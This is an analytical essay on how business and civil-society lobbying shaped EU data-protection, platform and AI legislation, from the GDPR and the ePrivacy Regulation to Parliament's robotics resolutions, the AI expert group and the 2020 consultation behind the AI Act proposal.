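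Copying shows that a member received a lobbyist's text and was willing to sign it, but not that the lobbyist changed what the member wanted. Hildén found that, with few exceptions, members on the left copied from civil rights groups and members on the right from multinational companies. Many therefore probably agreed with the text already, as with the matches that Suresh and colleagues found. Monica Horten, an academic who followed the law closely, warned in *EU privacy lobbying amendments* (2013) that condemning the scale of the lobbying was rather simplistic. But some members may have agreed to things they had not thought about. Marco Maas, who set up LobbyPlag, told The Independent that one German member had no idea where the wording of his amendment had come from.

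Corporate Europe Observatory also pointed out that nine of the 19 members belonged to the European Internet Foundation, a forum where politicians meet technology companies. That share is much higher than in Parliament as a whole, where a little over 70 of roughly 750 members belonged to the forum, according to *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018). However, politicians who work on internet law are more likely both to join such a forum and to table amendments to a data protection law, so the overlap would be large even if the forum had no effect.

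LobbyPlag's organisers also rated more than 3,100 amendments by their effect on privacy. They judged that 1,263 would weaken the law, 943 would strengthen it and 953 would do neither. The organisers were privacy activists, and their totals give trivial and major changes equal weight. The totals cover amendments that members proposed, whether or not Parliament adopted them.

### How much of the text survived

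In the first round of votes, Parliament's internal market committee adopted amendments copied from texts written by Amazon, eBay and AmCham EU, according to EDRi, which was itself lobbying on the law. But that committee only gave an opinion. The civil liberties committee was in charge of the text, and its rapporteur was Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green and outspoken privacy advocate.

To see how much of the leaked papers' wording survived in the position that Parliament adopted in March 2014, Hildén ran plagiarism software on the papers and the amendments in that position. The software looked for matching phrases of at least six words, allowing for small differences, and found little overlap. The closest match was with a paper from EDRi, at 16%. AmCham EU's paper scored 12%, but many of the matches were phrases that both texts had taken from the Commission's proposal. When Hildén read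 the two documents side by side, he found only one passage similar enough to call plagiarism. He put little weight on the exact percentages. The software could not detect successful requests to delete text, and it could miss changes of only a few words.

Ideas survived better than wording. Several lobby groups wanted lighter duties for "pseudonymous" data, in which a company replaces names with codes. Five members on different committees had tabled an identical definition taken from AmCham EU. Privacy advocates objected that a company can often still work out who someone is from the rest of the record. Parliament's position nevertheless included a presumption that profiling based on pseudonymous data does not significantly affect people, which spared companies from having a human assess the result. (The treatment of such data came up again when the Commission proposed to reopen the GDPR in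 2025.)

Hildén's software test covers Parliament's position, not the final law, which negotiators agreed in December 2015 after the Council had made large changes. LobbyPlag is therefore good evidence of how members drafted amendments but weak evidence of who shaped the GDPR.

### What the Snowden leaks changed

Rossi argues that business was winning in Parliament until June 2013 and that public attention then turned the debate around. He draws on the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", in which business loses power as an issue becomes more prominent. Politicians rely on companies for expertise when few voters are watching, but look for other advice when many are. Rossi counted articles on internet privacy in leading newspapers from the five largest member states and found that coverage tripled after the leaks. The civil liberties committee approved a stricter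 text that autumn with one vote against, and the full Parliament followed in March 2014 with 621 votes in favour. Albrecht said he was surprised that the political groups accepted his amendments within two hours.

Kalyanpur and Newman (2019) argue in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* that the money and connections that usually help a foreign multinational become a liability when public attention is high. EU institutions then worry about their legitimacy, and being seen to take instructions from American firms is worse for them than listening to European ones. In a shorter piece, *The GDPR transforms privacy rights for everyone*, they add that association with American firms also damaged European companies, which looked like their allies or tools.

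If public attention alone weakens business, any scandal that puts an industry in the newspapers should help its opponents in debates over other laws. But if the GDPR's critics were weakened because the public linked them to American spying, few later campaigns against business can expect the same help.

Laurer and Seidl also think the leaks kept the GDPR from being weakened. They used discourse network analysis, which maps which actors make the same arguments. According to Hildén's summary of their results for 103 actors, the law's supporters formed a smaller and looser network than its opponents before June 2013, and a larger and tighter one afterwards.

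All three accounts depend on a guess about what Parliament would have done without the Snowden leaks. The guess is reasonable, since the committees that gave opinions had sided with business on many points. But the civil liberties committee had not yet voted, and its rapporteur, Albrecht, was a Green who wanted a stronger law. Some of the evidence that business was winning comes from him and the justice commissioner, Viviane Reding, who both had good reason to warn about it. The leaks probably made Parliament's position stricter, though nobody can say by how much.

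Privacy advocates had much less effect on the Council. Hildén found that member governments mostly sided with business and wanted to keep exceptions for purposes such as security, and that the final GDPR was closer to their position than to Parliament's. This fits Dür and colleagues' finding that business does better with ministers than with MEPs. Accounts that stop at Parliament's 2014 vote therefore overstate what privacy advocates won.

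The GDPR exposed companies to much larger fines than the 1995 directive and required them to give people stronger rights, but it was considerably more favourable to them than Parliament's text. Some of the changes since Parliament's text may not have helped companies, which had wanted one set of rules across the EU. EDRi's *The lobby-tomy 5* blames industry lobbying for a final text with more national exceptions than the old directive had articles. Governments had their own reasons for wanting exceptions, however, so industry may be getting too much of the blame.

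### Business against business

Atikcan and Chalmers (2018), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, used a data set of lobbying activity to study why firms supported or opposed the GDPR, and found that a firm's main line of business mattered most. Finance and retail firms faced particular costs and had reason to lobby against the law. A larger and more varied group of firms was on the other side, and on this account, its greater lobbying power was part of the reason a strict law passed. Most accounts instead describe a fight between industry and privacy advocates.

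This is hard to reconcile with Laurer and Seidl's finding that the law's opponents had the stronger network before the leaks. But the two studies measure different things, and dividing lobbyists into two sides is crude for a law with dozens of disputed articles. A company could support replacing separate national laws with a single European regulation and still lobby to weaken half its provisions. Telecoms companies, for example, backed the Commission's plan to apply the rules to firms outside Europe, since this would bind their American competitors. Splits like this probably made it harder for business to oppose the whole law, but would have done less to stop companies weakening individual articles.

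Civil society was divided as well, for example over the "right to be forgotten". Christou and Rashid, in *Interest Group Lobbying in the European Union*, compared consultation submissions with successive versions of this right and interviewed 15 people involved in the lobbying or the negotiations. The hardest issue was what a company should have to do when asked to delete data it had already published or passed on. Reding and the European consumer organisation BEUC wanted extensive duties. Technology companies wanted narrow ones, and so did EDRi and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American group. Companies complained about cost and practicality, while EDRi feared that platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid legal trouble.

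An early Commission draft would have required the company to ensure that the data were erased elsewhere. After heavy lobbying by industry and the US government, the published proposal required it only to take reasonable steps to inform others of the request. Parliament then strengthened the duty for data published without a legal basis, and the Council cut it back to informing others. The maximum fine for breaching this right, however, rose from €500,000, or 1% of a company's worldwide turnover, in the proposal to €20 million, or 4%, in the final law.

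Industry therefore ended up with roughly the same duty as in the Commission's published proposal, but a much larger fine. A study that used the proposal as its baseline would record a loss for industry and miss what industry had gained before publication.

Christou and Rashid think the unplanned alliance between companies and free-speech groups helped both get what they wanted, and they cite other research in which mixed coalitions do well. They say they measure success, not influence. Several governments in the Council were worried about competitiveness anyway, and might have narrowed the duty even if EDRi had not written about it.

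### The ePrivacy Regulation, a law that never passed

The 2002 ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications and requires websites to ask for consent before they store most cookies. In January 2017, the Commission proposed to replace it with a stricter regulation. Parliament settled its position that October, but the Council did not agree on its own until February 2021. The negotiations that followed produced no agreement, and in 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The old directive stayed in force throughout, which benefited companies that earned their money by tracking people online.

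According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital* (2026), a court document from a lawsuit by a group of US states over Google's advertising business quotes the company as having written that "we have been successful in slowing down and delaying the [ePrivacy Regulation] process". Google added that it had worked behind the scenes with other companies.

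Companies' own accounts of their lobbying, written for colleagues they had no need to mislead about their aims, are rarely available. This one is better evidence of what Google was trying to do than of what it achieved, because lobbyists like to tell colleagues that their work has paid off, and the states' lawyers chose the passages that helped their case. The two campaign groups write that a lobbying campaign led by big technology companies in 2018 prevented a stronger law, but the quotation does not establish that. Telecoms companies and publishers also lobbied against the proposal, and governments disagreed among themselves, for instance about how far telecoms companies should keep data for the police. Nobody has shown that the proposal would have passed if none of these companies had lobbied against it.

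Blocking a law is easier than rewriting it. A company that wants a new clause needs someone to table it, a majority in Parliament or the Council to back it, and negotiators to defend it in the trilogue. Disagreement among governments is enough to stop a law. But blocking is useful only to those who can accept the existing rules. Many companies stood to gain from the GDPR replacing differing national laws, so delaying it was less attractive.

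The standard measures of lobbying success are bad at detecting success in blocking a law. In the formula that Dür and colleagues use, everyone scores zero if the existing law stays as it is, so companies that wanted no change score the same as campaigners who wanted change. Klüver's analysis of final outcomes covers only adopted laws, so it would leave the case out. Both approaches may therefore understate how well business does, although business also loses when campaigners block a law that it wants.

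The ePrivacy case also suggests that public attention is not enough to defeat business. In the spring of 2018, newspapers were full of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and the GDPR was about to take effect. But attention seems to have influenced the GDPR mainly through members of Parliament, who had to vote in public, whereas ministers can let a proposal sit in a Council working party without casting a vote they would have to explain.

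### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

In December 2020, the Commission proposed two laws on online platforms, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2022. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers how platforms deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers, treat their competitors and the businesses that depend on them.

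Industry had far more access to the Commission than anyone else. In 2021, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, counted 271 meetings between senior Commission officials and lobbyists on the proposed Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act. About 200 of these (75%) were with industry. Such counts rely on what officials disclose, so they miss meetings with junior officials and informal contacts. They also group Google and its commercial critics together as "industry", although these companies often wanted opposite things from platform law.

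In the DSA, the large platforms kept the protections that mattered most to them. Since 2000, EU law had exempted them from liability for illegal material posted by users as long as they did not know about it, or removed it promptly once they did. The DSA preserves this exemption and rules out a general duty to monitor what users post, as the platforms wanted. Many digital-rights groups had asked for the same, for the reason EDRi gave in the dispute over the right to be forgotten, so the outcome does not show that the platforms' lobbying was decisive.

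In return, the platforms got many new duties. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) describes the law as combining the exemption with obligations to reduce the risks that services create, such as hate speech and disinformation. The Commission itself supervises how platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU carry out these obligations. Campaigners and some members of Parliament also wanted to ban ads based on tracking people, which would have hit Google and Facebook very hard. The DSA bans platforms from using profiling to target ads at children, or using sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation to target ads at anyone, but leaves most targeted advertising legal.

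The gatekeepers did worse on the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Apple argued publicly that letting people install iPhone apps from outside its store would be dangerous, but the law requires Apple to allow it. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above competitors', and the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The 1995 and 2002 directives had at least given companies familiar rules to defend. The starting point for the DMA was competition law, which the gatekeepers had good reason to prefer because it required the Commission to bring cases one by one, often over many years.

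The large technology companies could not count on other businesses to help them oppose the Digital Markets Act (DMA). App developers, publishers and online retailers had complained for years about the terms on which they reached their customers, and many of them lobbied for the DMA. Publishers had sided with the technology companies over the ePrivacy Regulation because they too relied on advertising that tracks readers. Because businesses were divided over the DMA, a government could vote to restrain Apple and Google and still say it was helping industry, which was much harder to argue for the ePrivacy Regulation.

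## Parliament's resolutions on robotics and AI and the Commission's expert group, 2017 to 2020

Parliament made the first formal request for EU rules on artificial intelligence in February 2017. It asked the Commission for a law on who pays when a robot causes harm, a register of advanced robots, a new EU agency, and a study of whether some robots should become legal persons. The Commission did not propose an AI law until 2021, and by then Parliament had changed its position on much of this list.

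### How the 2017 resolution came about

The idea may have come from Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, who spoke to Parliament's legal affairs committee in September 2014. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016) credits him with starting the debate that led the committee to set up a working group. The university had an obvious reason to credit him, since the notice appeared on the website of a summer school he ran. But National Law Review also describes the later resolution as based on reports from RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project that the university led.

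The committee created the working group on 20 January 2015 and included members from three other committees, on industry, the internal market and employment. The group met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016 and heard stakeholders, scientists and lawyers (Mańko, *New laws needed for robots*, 2017). The committee also held a workshop with national parliaments in October 2016. The draft programme lists a session on whether AI will bring "utopia or destruction", with Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padua among the speakers (European Parliament, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Companies had some access, but lawyers and researchers seem to have shaped the work more than manufacturers.

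Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, wrote the report. Her draft of May 2016 went to six other committees for their opinions. The legal affairs committee then approved the report by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence*. The resolution includes some of the other committees' wording, such as the transport committee's definition of autonomous transport, which appears almost word for word.

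Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. Its press release, reprinted in EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), reports a vote of 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Its official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, reports 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Both counts put the votes in favour above the 376 that an Article 225 request needed in a Parliament of 751 seats.

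Parliament voted down a "robot tax" that would have paid for retraining workers whom robots had replaced. The International Federation of Robotics welcomed the decision, saying the tax would have hurt competitiveness and jobs, according to Insurance Journal (2017). Delvaux complained that the parties responsible had "disregarded the concerns of our citizens", as New Atlas reported. The robotics industry got the result it wanted, but the parties that rejected the tax may have opposed it anyway.

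### What Parliament asked for

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on civil liability. Under the EU's product liability law of 1985, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and the causal link between them. Parliament thought this would not work for machines that learn from experience and then behave in ways their makers did not foresee.

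Parliament described two approaches to liability for harm caused by robots and left the choice to the Commission. For example, a delivery robot might knock over a cyclist while taking a short cut it had taught itself, with nobody able to find a faulty part or a careless instruction. Under strict liability, the cyclist would have to prove only the injury and that the robot's harmful functioning had caused it. Under a "risk management approach", the person liable would be whoever could have reduced the risk, even if that person had not been careless. Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to compensate victims when no insurance applied.

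The other requests were more tentative. Parliament wanted an EU register for advanced robots "where relevant and necessary", and asked the Commission to consider creating an agency that would give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory advice. An annexed charter contained a voluntary code for engineers and model "licences" for designers and users. Designers were to build in kill switches and make sure people could tell they were dealing with a robot.

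Parliament defined a smart robot as having at least a minor physical support, so a program that sorts job applications would not have qualified. Parts of the resolution did cover software, including a statement that it should always be possible to give the reasons for an AI-assisted decision that substantially affects someone's life. But most of its concrete requests concerned moving machines that could hit people, rather than the chatbots and hiring tools that later dominated the debate.

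The resolution asked the Commission to study six options. The last, which drew the most attention, was to create a legal status "in the long run" so that the most sophisticated robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution also said that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personality but did not endorse it, a distinction that many news reports did not make clear.

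### A consultation that opened nine days before the vote

Parliament ran its own public consultation on robotics and AI, which is unusual because the Commission normally does the consulting. European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) announced it on 7 February, nine days before the plenary vote, so the answers could not affect the resolution. Parliament meant them to inform later initiatives and a study of the cost of not having EU rules. That study, European Parliamentary Research Service (2019), dealt with liability and insurance.

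Parliament's consultation had two questionnaires, one for the general public with 15 questions and one for specialists with 17 general questions and 47 optional ones on particular policies (Evas, 2017, *Public consultation on robotics and Artificial Intelligence*). EDRi (2017) answered the specialist version, which asked about the options in Delvaux's draft report. By the time the consultation closed on 1 June, Parliament had received 298 complete responses, 259 from individuals and 39 from organisations.

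Ninety per cent of respondents said that regulation was necessary, and 96% of those wanted it at EU or international level. As in any open consultation, the respondents were self-selected. Of the individual respondents, 72% were men and 65% had at least a master's degree. "Regulation" could also mean anything from a labelling rule to a ban.

In *Response to the European Parliament's Public Consultation on Civil Law Rules*, New (2017) objected that the questions seemed designed to win support for a policy based on fear. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. His objection was fair for some of the questions, one of which asked whether AI was a threat to humanity. Most respondents still viewed both robots and AI positively.

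### The letter against electronic personality

In March 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a lecturer in law at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. More than 150 experts had signed by mid-April, according to Euronews (2018), and UP' Magazine later counted 220. Nevejans had already argued against giving robots legal personality in a 2016 study of Delvaux's draft for Parliament's legal affairs committee, but the committee kept the option in.

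On technical grounds, the letter's signatories argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and had a picture of them "distorted by science fiction". On legal grounds, they argued that a robot could not have the status of a human being without acquiring human rights, and could not be treated like a company because a company has people who represent and direct it.

Critics also worried about who would end up paying. As The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* explains, electronic personality would shift responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. The cyclist would then have a claim against a machine whose only money was what its makers and owners had paid into a fund. Parliament's list of options included limited liability for those who contributed to such a fund, so a manufacturer might have been able to pay in and owe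 nothing more.

EUnited Robotics, a European manufacturers' association, opposed electronic personality, although manufacturers might have been expected to like the idea. It also opposed new liability rules for industrial robots, as Heney (2017) reported in *European Parliament’s motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, and people from the robotics industry also signed the letter, forming another mixed coalition like the one over the right to be forgotten. The signatories asked for EU rules that would encourage innovation and protect users, and did not object to regulation as such.

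The letter's signatories got what they wanted when the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 did not propose electronic personality, but it is much less clear that they caused this. In an appeal published by SIDO Lyon (2018), Nevejans wrote that the strategy "could include" legal personality for autonomous robots. There is little sign that the Commission ever planned to include it, so the letter may not have changed the outcome.

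The Commission had by then replied formally to the resolution. In its May 2017 answer, it agreed on the "need for legal certainty as to the allocation of liability", according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics*. It promised to work with Parliament and the member states and to hold its own public consultation. It also announced work on product liability, insurance and certification for self-driving cars, and research funding, but it did not propose the directive. Parliament also became more cautious. Its resolution of February 2019, summarised by Parltrack, recommended care over any comprehensive AI law and asked the Commission to keep checking whether existing laws were adequate.

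### The High-Level Expert Group

In March 2018 the Commission invited applications for an expert group that would draft ethical guidelines and help build a wider "European AI Alliance" (European Commission, 2018). It appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on AI that June. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group, which published its guidelines in April 2019 and its policy recommendations two months later.

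Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* describes the group as dominated by industry representatives. The membership list printed in the guidelines partly supports this, since industry was the largest bloc but not a majority. A little under half the members came from companies, including Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and Airbus, or from trade associations such as DigitalEurope. About a third came from universities and research institutes. The consumer organisation BEUC, the digital-rights group Access Now and the European Trade Union Confederation had one member each, and only a few others came from civil society. The exact industry share depends on how one counts people such as Francesca Rossi, who joined from IBM but had been a professor for most of her career.

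Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of only four ethicists in the group by his own count, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they came out. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, had spent months drawing up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry members, and others who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on dropping the term "red lines" as well. The group deleted three items and weakened the rest, and the published text uses the term "critical concerns" instead.

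Under the new wording, citizen scoring was a critical concern that governments should approach carefully, rather than a red line they should not cross. Metzinger called the exercise "ethics washing", in which companies encourage long debates about ethics to delay binding law.

His account is unusually specific and names the people involved, but it is one participant's version of closed discussions. It also does not show industry on one side and everyone else on the other. Bergmann, who helped write the red lines, worked for a company, while some of those who wanted a more positive document did not. The account is good evidence that members changed the text for reasons other than accuracy, but weaker evidence that industry could have done this alone.

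The group's defenders replied that nobody had intended the guidelines to replace legislation. The guidelines state that they are not a substitute for regulation and do not aim to deter it. Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who coordinated the group's work for the Commission, also described them in a 2019 article as a complement to law. Metzinger partly agreed with the defence, calling the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of but also the best document in the world on the subject.

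The group's recommendations of June 2019 are probably the stronger answer to him. The group called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals and for rules proportionate to risk. It also urged governments not to give AI systems or robots legal personality, which it considered incompatible with human responsibility. A group that existed only to delay regulation would be unlikely to have asked for a ban two months after the guidelines. However, it recommended nothing on autonomous weapons that the EU could enforce.

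### The three resolutions of October 2020

When Parliament returned to the subject, the Commission had already committed to legislating. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office as Commission president, and in February 2020 the Commission opened a consultation on a White Paper. Parliament could therefore influence the law's content, but it deserves little credit for the decision to legislate.

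On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted three resolutions, two of which included a complete draft regulation. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish socialist, wrote the one on ethics, which passed by 559 votes to 44. Its draft regulation would have made safety, transparency, human oversight, freedom from bias, social responsibility, gender equality and environmental sustainability legal duties for high-risk AI. National authorities would have assessed high-risk systems and issued a European certificate of ethical compliance. This went well beyond the expert group's requirements, which covered similar topics but were voluntary.

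Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote the resolution on civil liability, which passed by 626 votes to 25. It would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. It would have capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some kinds of economic loss. For other AI systems, it would have presumed the operator at fault unless the operator proved otherwise. The resolution also said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, so Parliament abandoned the idea of an "electronic person", which it had suggested less than four years earlier.

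The third resolution, by the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné, concerned intellectual property. Parliament did not use Article 225 and attached no draft law. It wanted existing copyright rules to apply when a person uses AI as a tool, but doubted that works AI produces by itself should get copyright, because originality is tied to a human author. Parliament asked for few binding measures and mainly wanted the Commission to examine whether the existing rules were adequate.

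### What became of the requests

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The table compares Parliament's main requests with that proposal.

| Parliament's request | The 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Register of advanced robots (2017) | A public EU database, mainly of high-risk AI software |
| EU agency for robotics and AI (2017) | No agency, but a board of national authorities with the Commission in the chair |
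| Study of electronic personality (2017) | Nothing |
| Kill switches and robots identifiable as robots (2017, voluntary) | Binding duties to let people stop high-risk systems, and to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
| Legal duties for high-risk AI (2020) | Included, on safety, data quality, transparency and human oversight |
| Duties on gender equality and the environment (2020) | Voluntary codes of conduct only |
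| Assessment and certificates from national authorities (2020) | Self-assessment by the provider in most cases |
| Liability and compulsory insurance (2017 and 2020) | Left to separate laws |
| Clarification of intellectual property (2020) | Nothing |

The Commission's proposal included a fair number of Parliament's requests, but several of them may have had another source. The Commission wrote that its requirements for high-risk AI drew on the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested, and databases and user warnings are common in EU product law. The proposal also banned social scoring by public authorities, one of Metzinger's red lines, which the group had softened two years earlier. It did not cover autonomous weapons because it excluded military AI.

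Parliament lost most clearly on certification. It had asked for public authorities to check high-risk AI, but the Commission let most providers check their own systems, as much of the industry preferred.

The Commission did not propose new liability rules until September 2022, when it put forward two directives. One revised the 1985 product liability law to cover software explicitly, including AI, and to make it easier for victims to prove a defect in complex products. Parliament and the Council adopted this revision in 2024, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes producers liable even if they were not careless, so the cyclist's position is better than in 2017, at least if the robot was defective.

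The other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, was for people who had to prove fault, such as a job applicant whom a company had rejected because of a biased hiring system. Courts could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. In some cases they could also have presumed that a breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise. The proposal went much less far than Voss's 2020 draft. It would not have made operators strictly liable or required them to have insurance, although the Commission promised to look at both again later.

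BEUC thought the directive placed too great a burden on victims, and industry associations thought it unnecessary after the AI Act and the new product liability law. Many governments were also unenthusiastic. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Voss, by then Parliament's rapporteur on the directive, objected strongly and blamed lobbying by technology companies.

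The companies that opposed the directive got what they wanted, but Voss's explanation is hard to test. The announcement came in the same week that US vice-president JD Vance criticised EU technology rules at a summit in Paris, and it was part of a wider Commission effort to cut regulation. The Council was so reluctant that the proposal might have failed anyway. Victims of harm not caused by a defective product still rely on national fault rules, which differ between member states and which Parliament had set out to harmonise in 2017.

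## The 2020 consultation on AI and the Commission's proposal of 2021

The Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020 and opened a public consultation on it the next day. The paper proposed binding rules for the riskiest uses of AI but left much of their content open. The consultation closed on 14 June, after more than sixteen weeks rather than the usual twelve, and drew over 1,200 replies. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal came closest to what business groups wanted on who checks a risky system before it goes on sale. It was closer to what civil society groups wanted on the definition of AI and, in part, on facial recognition.

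### The questions and the replies

The questionnaire had three parts. One covered how the EU should support AI research, skills and small companies. Another covered what worried respondents about AI, whether existing laws were enough, which requirements AI should have to meet, and who should check that it does. The last covered safety and liability. Most questions had fixed answers, often on a scale from 1 to 5, but 18 allowed comments.

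The requirements that respondents could choose from came largely from the White Paper and included good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Respondents had to write in any others they wanted.

The Commission counted 1,215 contributions. Individuals sent 406 of them and business groups 352. Another 160 came from civil society, in which the Commission included 129 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 22 trade unions and nine consumer organisations. Universities and research institutes sent 152, public authorities 73, and others 72. Business groups sent 29% of all contributions, or 44% excluding those from individuals. The Commission also received over 450 position papers, though later studies work with 408 or 440.

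In the Commission's summary of the replies, 42% of respondents wanted a new law on AI, 33% thought adapting existing laws might be enough, and only 3% considered existing laws sufficient as they were. Respondents worried most about breaches of fundamental rights and about discrimination. They rated skills as the most important of the measures to support AI, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*.

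About 55% of business respondents agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, compared with 43% of all respondents.

### What business and civil society wanted

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses the fixed answers to compare the preferences of different kinds of organisation. Of the 1,216 contributions, it excludes 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. The remaining 505 came from organisations, of which 201 (39.8%) were companies or business associations. Judging by the Commission's totals, more than half of the unidentified replies probably came from individuals, but excluding them must also have removed dozens of European companies and associations.

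The two indices are each the average of six answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The index of concern covers danger to safety, breaches of fundamental rights, discrimination, actions that nobody can explain, difficulty in getting compensation, and inaccuracy. The index of support for strict rules covers the importance of mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and liability and safety. The scores in the table are predictions from a statistical model, based on the roughly 400 organisations that answered the relevant questions.

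| Type of organisation | Number in sample | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business groups | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business groups were less worried than the others and less keen on strict rules, but their average score for strict rules was still above 4, the point on the scale just below "very important". In 2020, industry and civil society mostly disagreed about the form regulation should take, and few organisations on either side wanted no rules at all.

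The disagreement may have been wider than these scores suggest. NGOs were already close to the top of the scale, so they had little room to show that they wanted more. The scores also measure how important respondents considered a subject, not how strict they wanted the rule to be. A company and an NGO could both give human oversight the full five points even if the company wanted to arrange it however it liked and the NGO wanted an inspector. The written comments show such differences. PICUM, a network that defends the rights of undocumented migrants, wanted "a trusted external actor" to judge whether systems complied. DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies, asked the Commission to "avoid burdensome requirements" for companies that sell worldwide.

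Technology companies and their associations were about 0.4 points less concerned about AI than other businesses, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Their support for strict rules was similar, at 4.06 compared with 4.22 for other businesses. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology companies may want a predictable legal environment in a fast-changing field, which is plausible but cannot be established from the consultation answers.

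The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. Sector strength is measured by an index that combines 17 indicators, such as the number of AI companies per head and start-up funding. Predicted business support for strict rules falls from about 4.4 where the sector is weakest to 4.1 where it is strongest, and business concern falls from 4.1 to 3.8. Companies in the stronger countries may expect to gain more from a single European market with light rules, while NGOs there may have seen more of the harm AI can do. The pattern held when organisations based in Belgium were excluded, many of which are there only to be near the EU institutions.

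The study measures respondents' preferences but not their influence. It does not compare the answers with the Commission's proposal or the final law, so it cannot show who got their way or why. The answers also date from 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the questionnaire had no questions about the general-purpose models that later became the most disputed subject in the negotiations.

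### From the replies to a draft law

After the White Paper, the Commission consulted further by publishing a short outline of its plans in July 2020 and holding workshops. The outline drew more than 130 comments, according to the Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021). The Commission also paid a group of consultancies, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, to analyse the replies and estimate what the law would cost companies.

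In December 2020 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal panel for impact assessments, gave a negative opinion on the first draft of the assessment. It later published this opinion together with its second (Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021)). The Board wanted the department to "better use the results of the stakeholder consultation" and to discuss different groups in a more balanced way, including small companies and relevant minority views. It also asked why officials had chosen the four practices they proposed to ban, and how they had drawn up the list of high-risk systems.

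The department resubmitted the assessment in February 2021 and got a positive opinion in March. The Board's only remaining criticism was that the assessment did not justify its cost figures. This suggests that the department had improved its account of the consultation, though the replies may not have changed the policy. The November 2020 draft already contained four prohibited practices, the same number as the final proposal, so the revision may have explained choices officials had already made.

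The Board pressed hardest on costs, which most respondents had hardly raised. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission paid for, found that up to 84% of 408 position papers did not explicitly mention the costs of regulation. Even among business groups, only 17% mentioned compliance costs. An argument can evidently carry weight inside the Commission even if few people make it in a consultation, which is a problem for any study that infers influence from the number of submissions.

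### How the proposal compared with the submissions

Respondents were reacting to the White Paper, so it makes sense to compare the proposal with it. The table shows how the Commission's position on the main disputed subjects changed between the two.

| Subject | White Paper, February 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | No precise legal definition | A broad one, covering machine learning, systems based on logical rules, and statistical methods |
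| High-risk AI | Risky uses in risky sectors, plus a few uses that always count, such as hiring | AI in products that already need outside safety testing, plus listed uses in eight areas |
| Checks before sale | An "objective, prior conformity assessment" | Self-assessment by the provider for most of the listed uses |
| Remote biometric identification | A public debate on when to allow it | A ban on live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
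| AI that is not high-risk | A voluntary quality label | Voluntary codes of conduct, and a duty to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |

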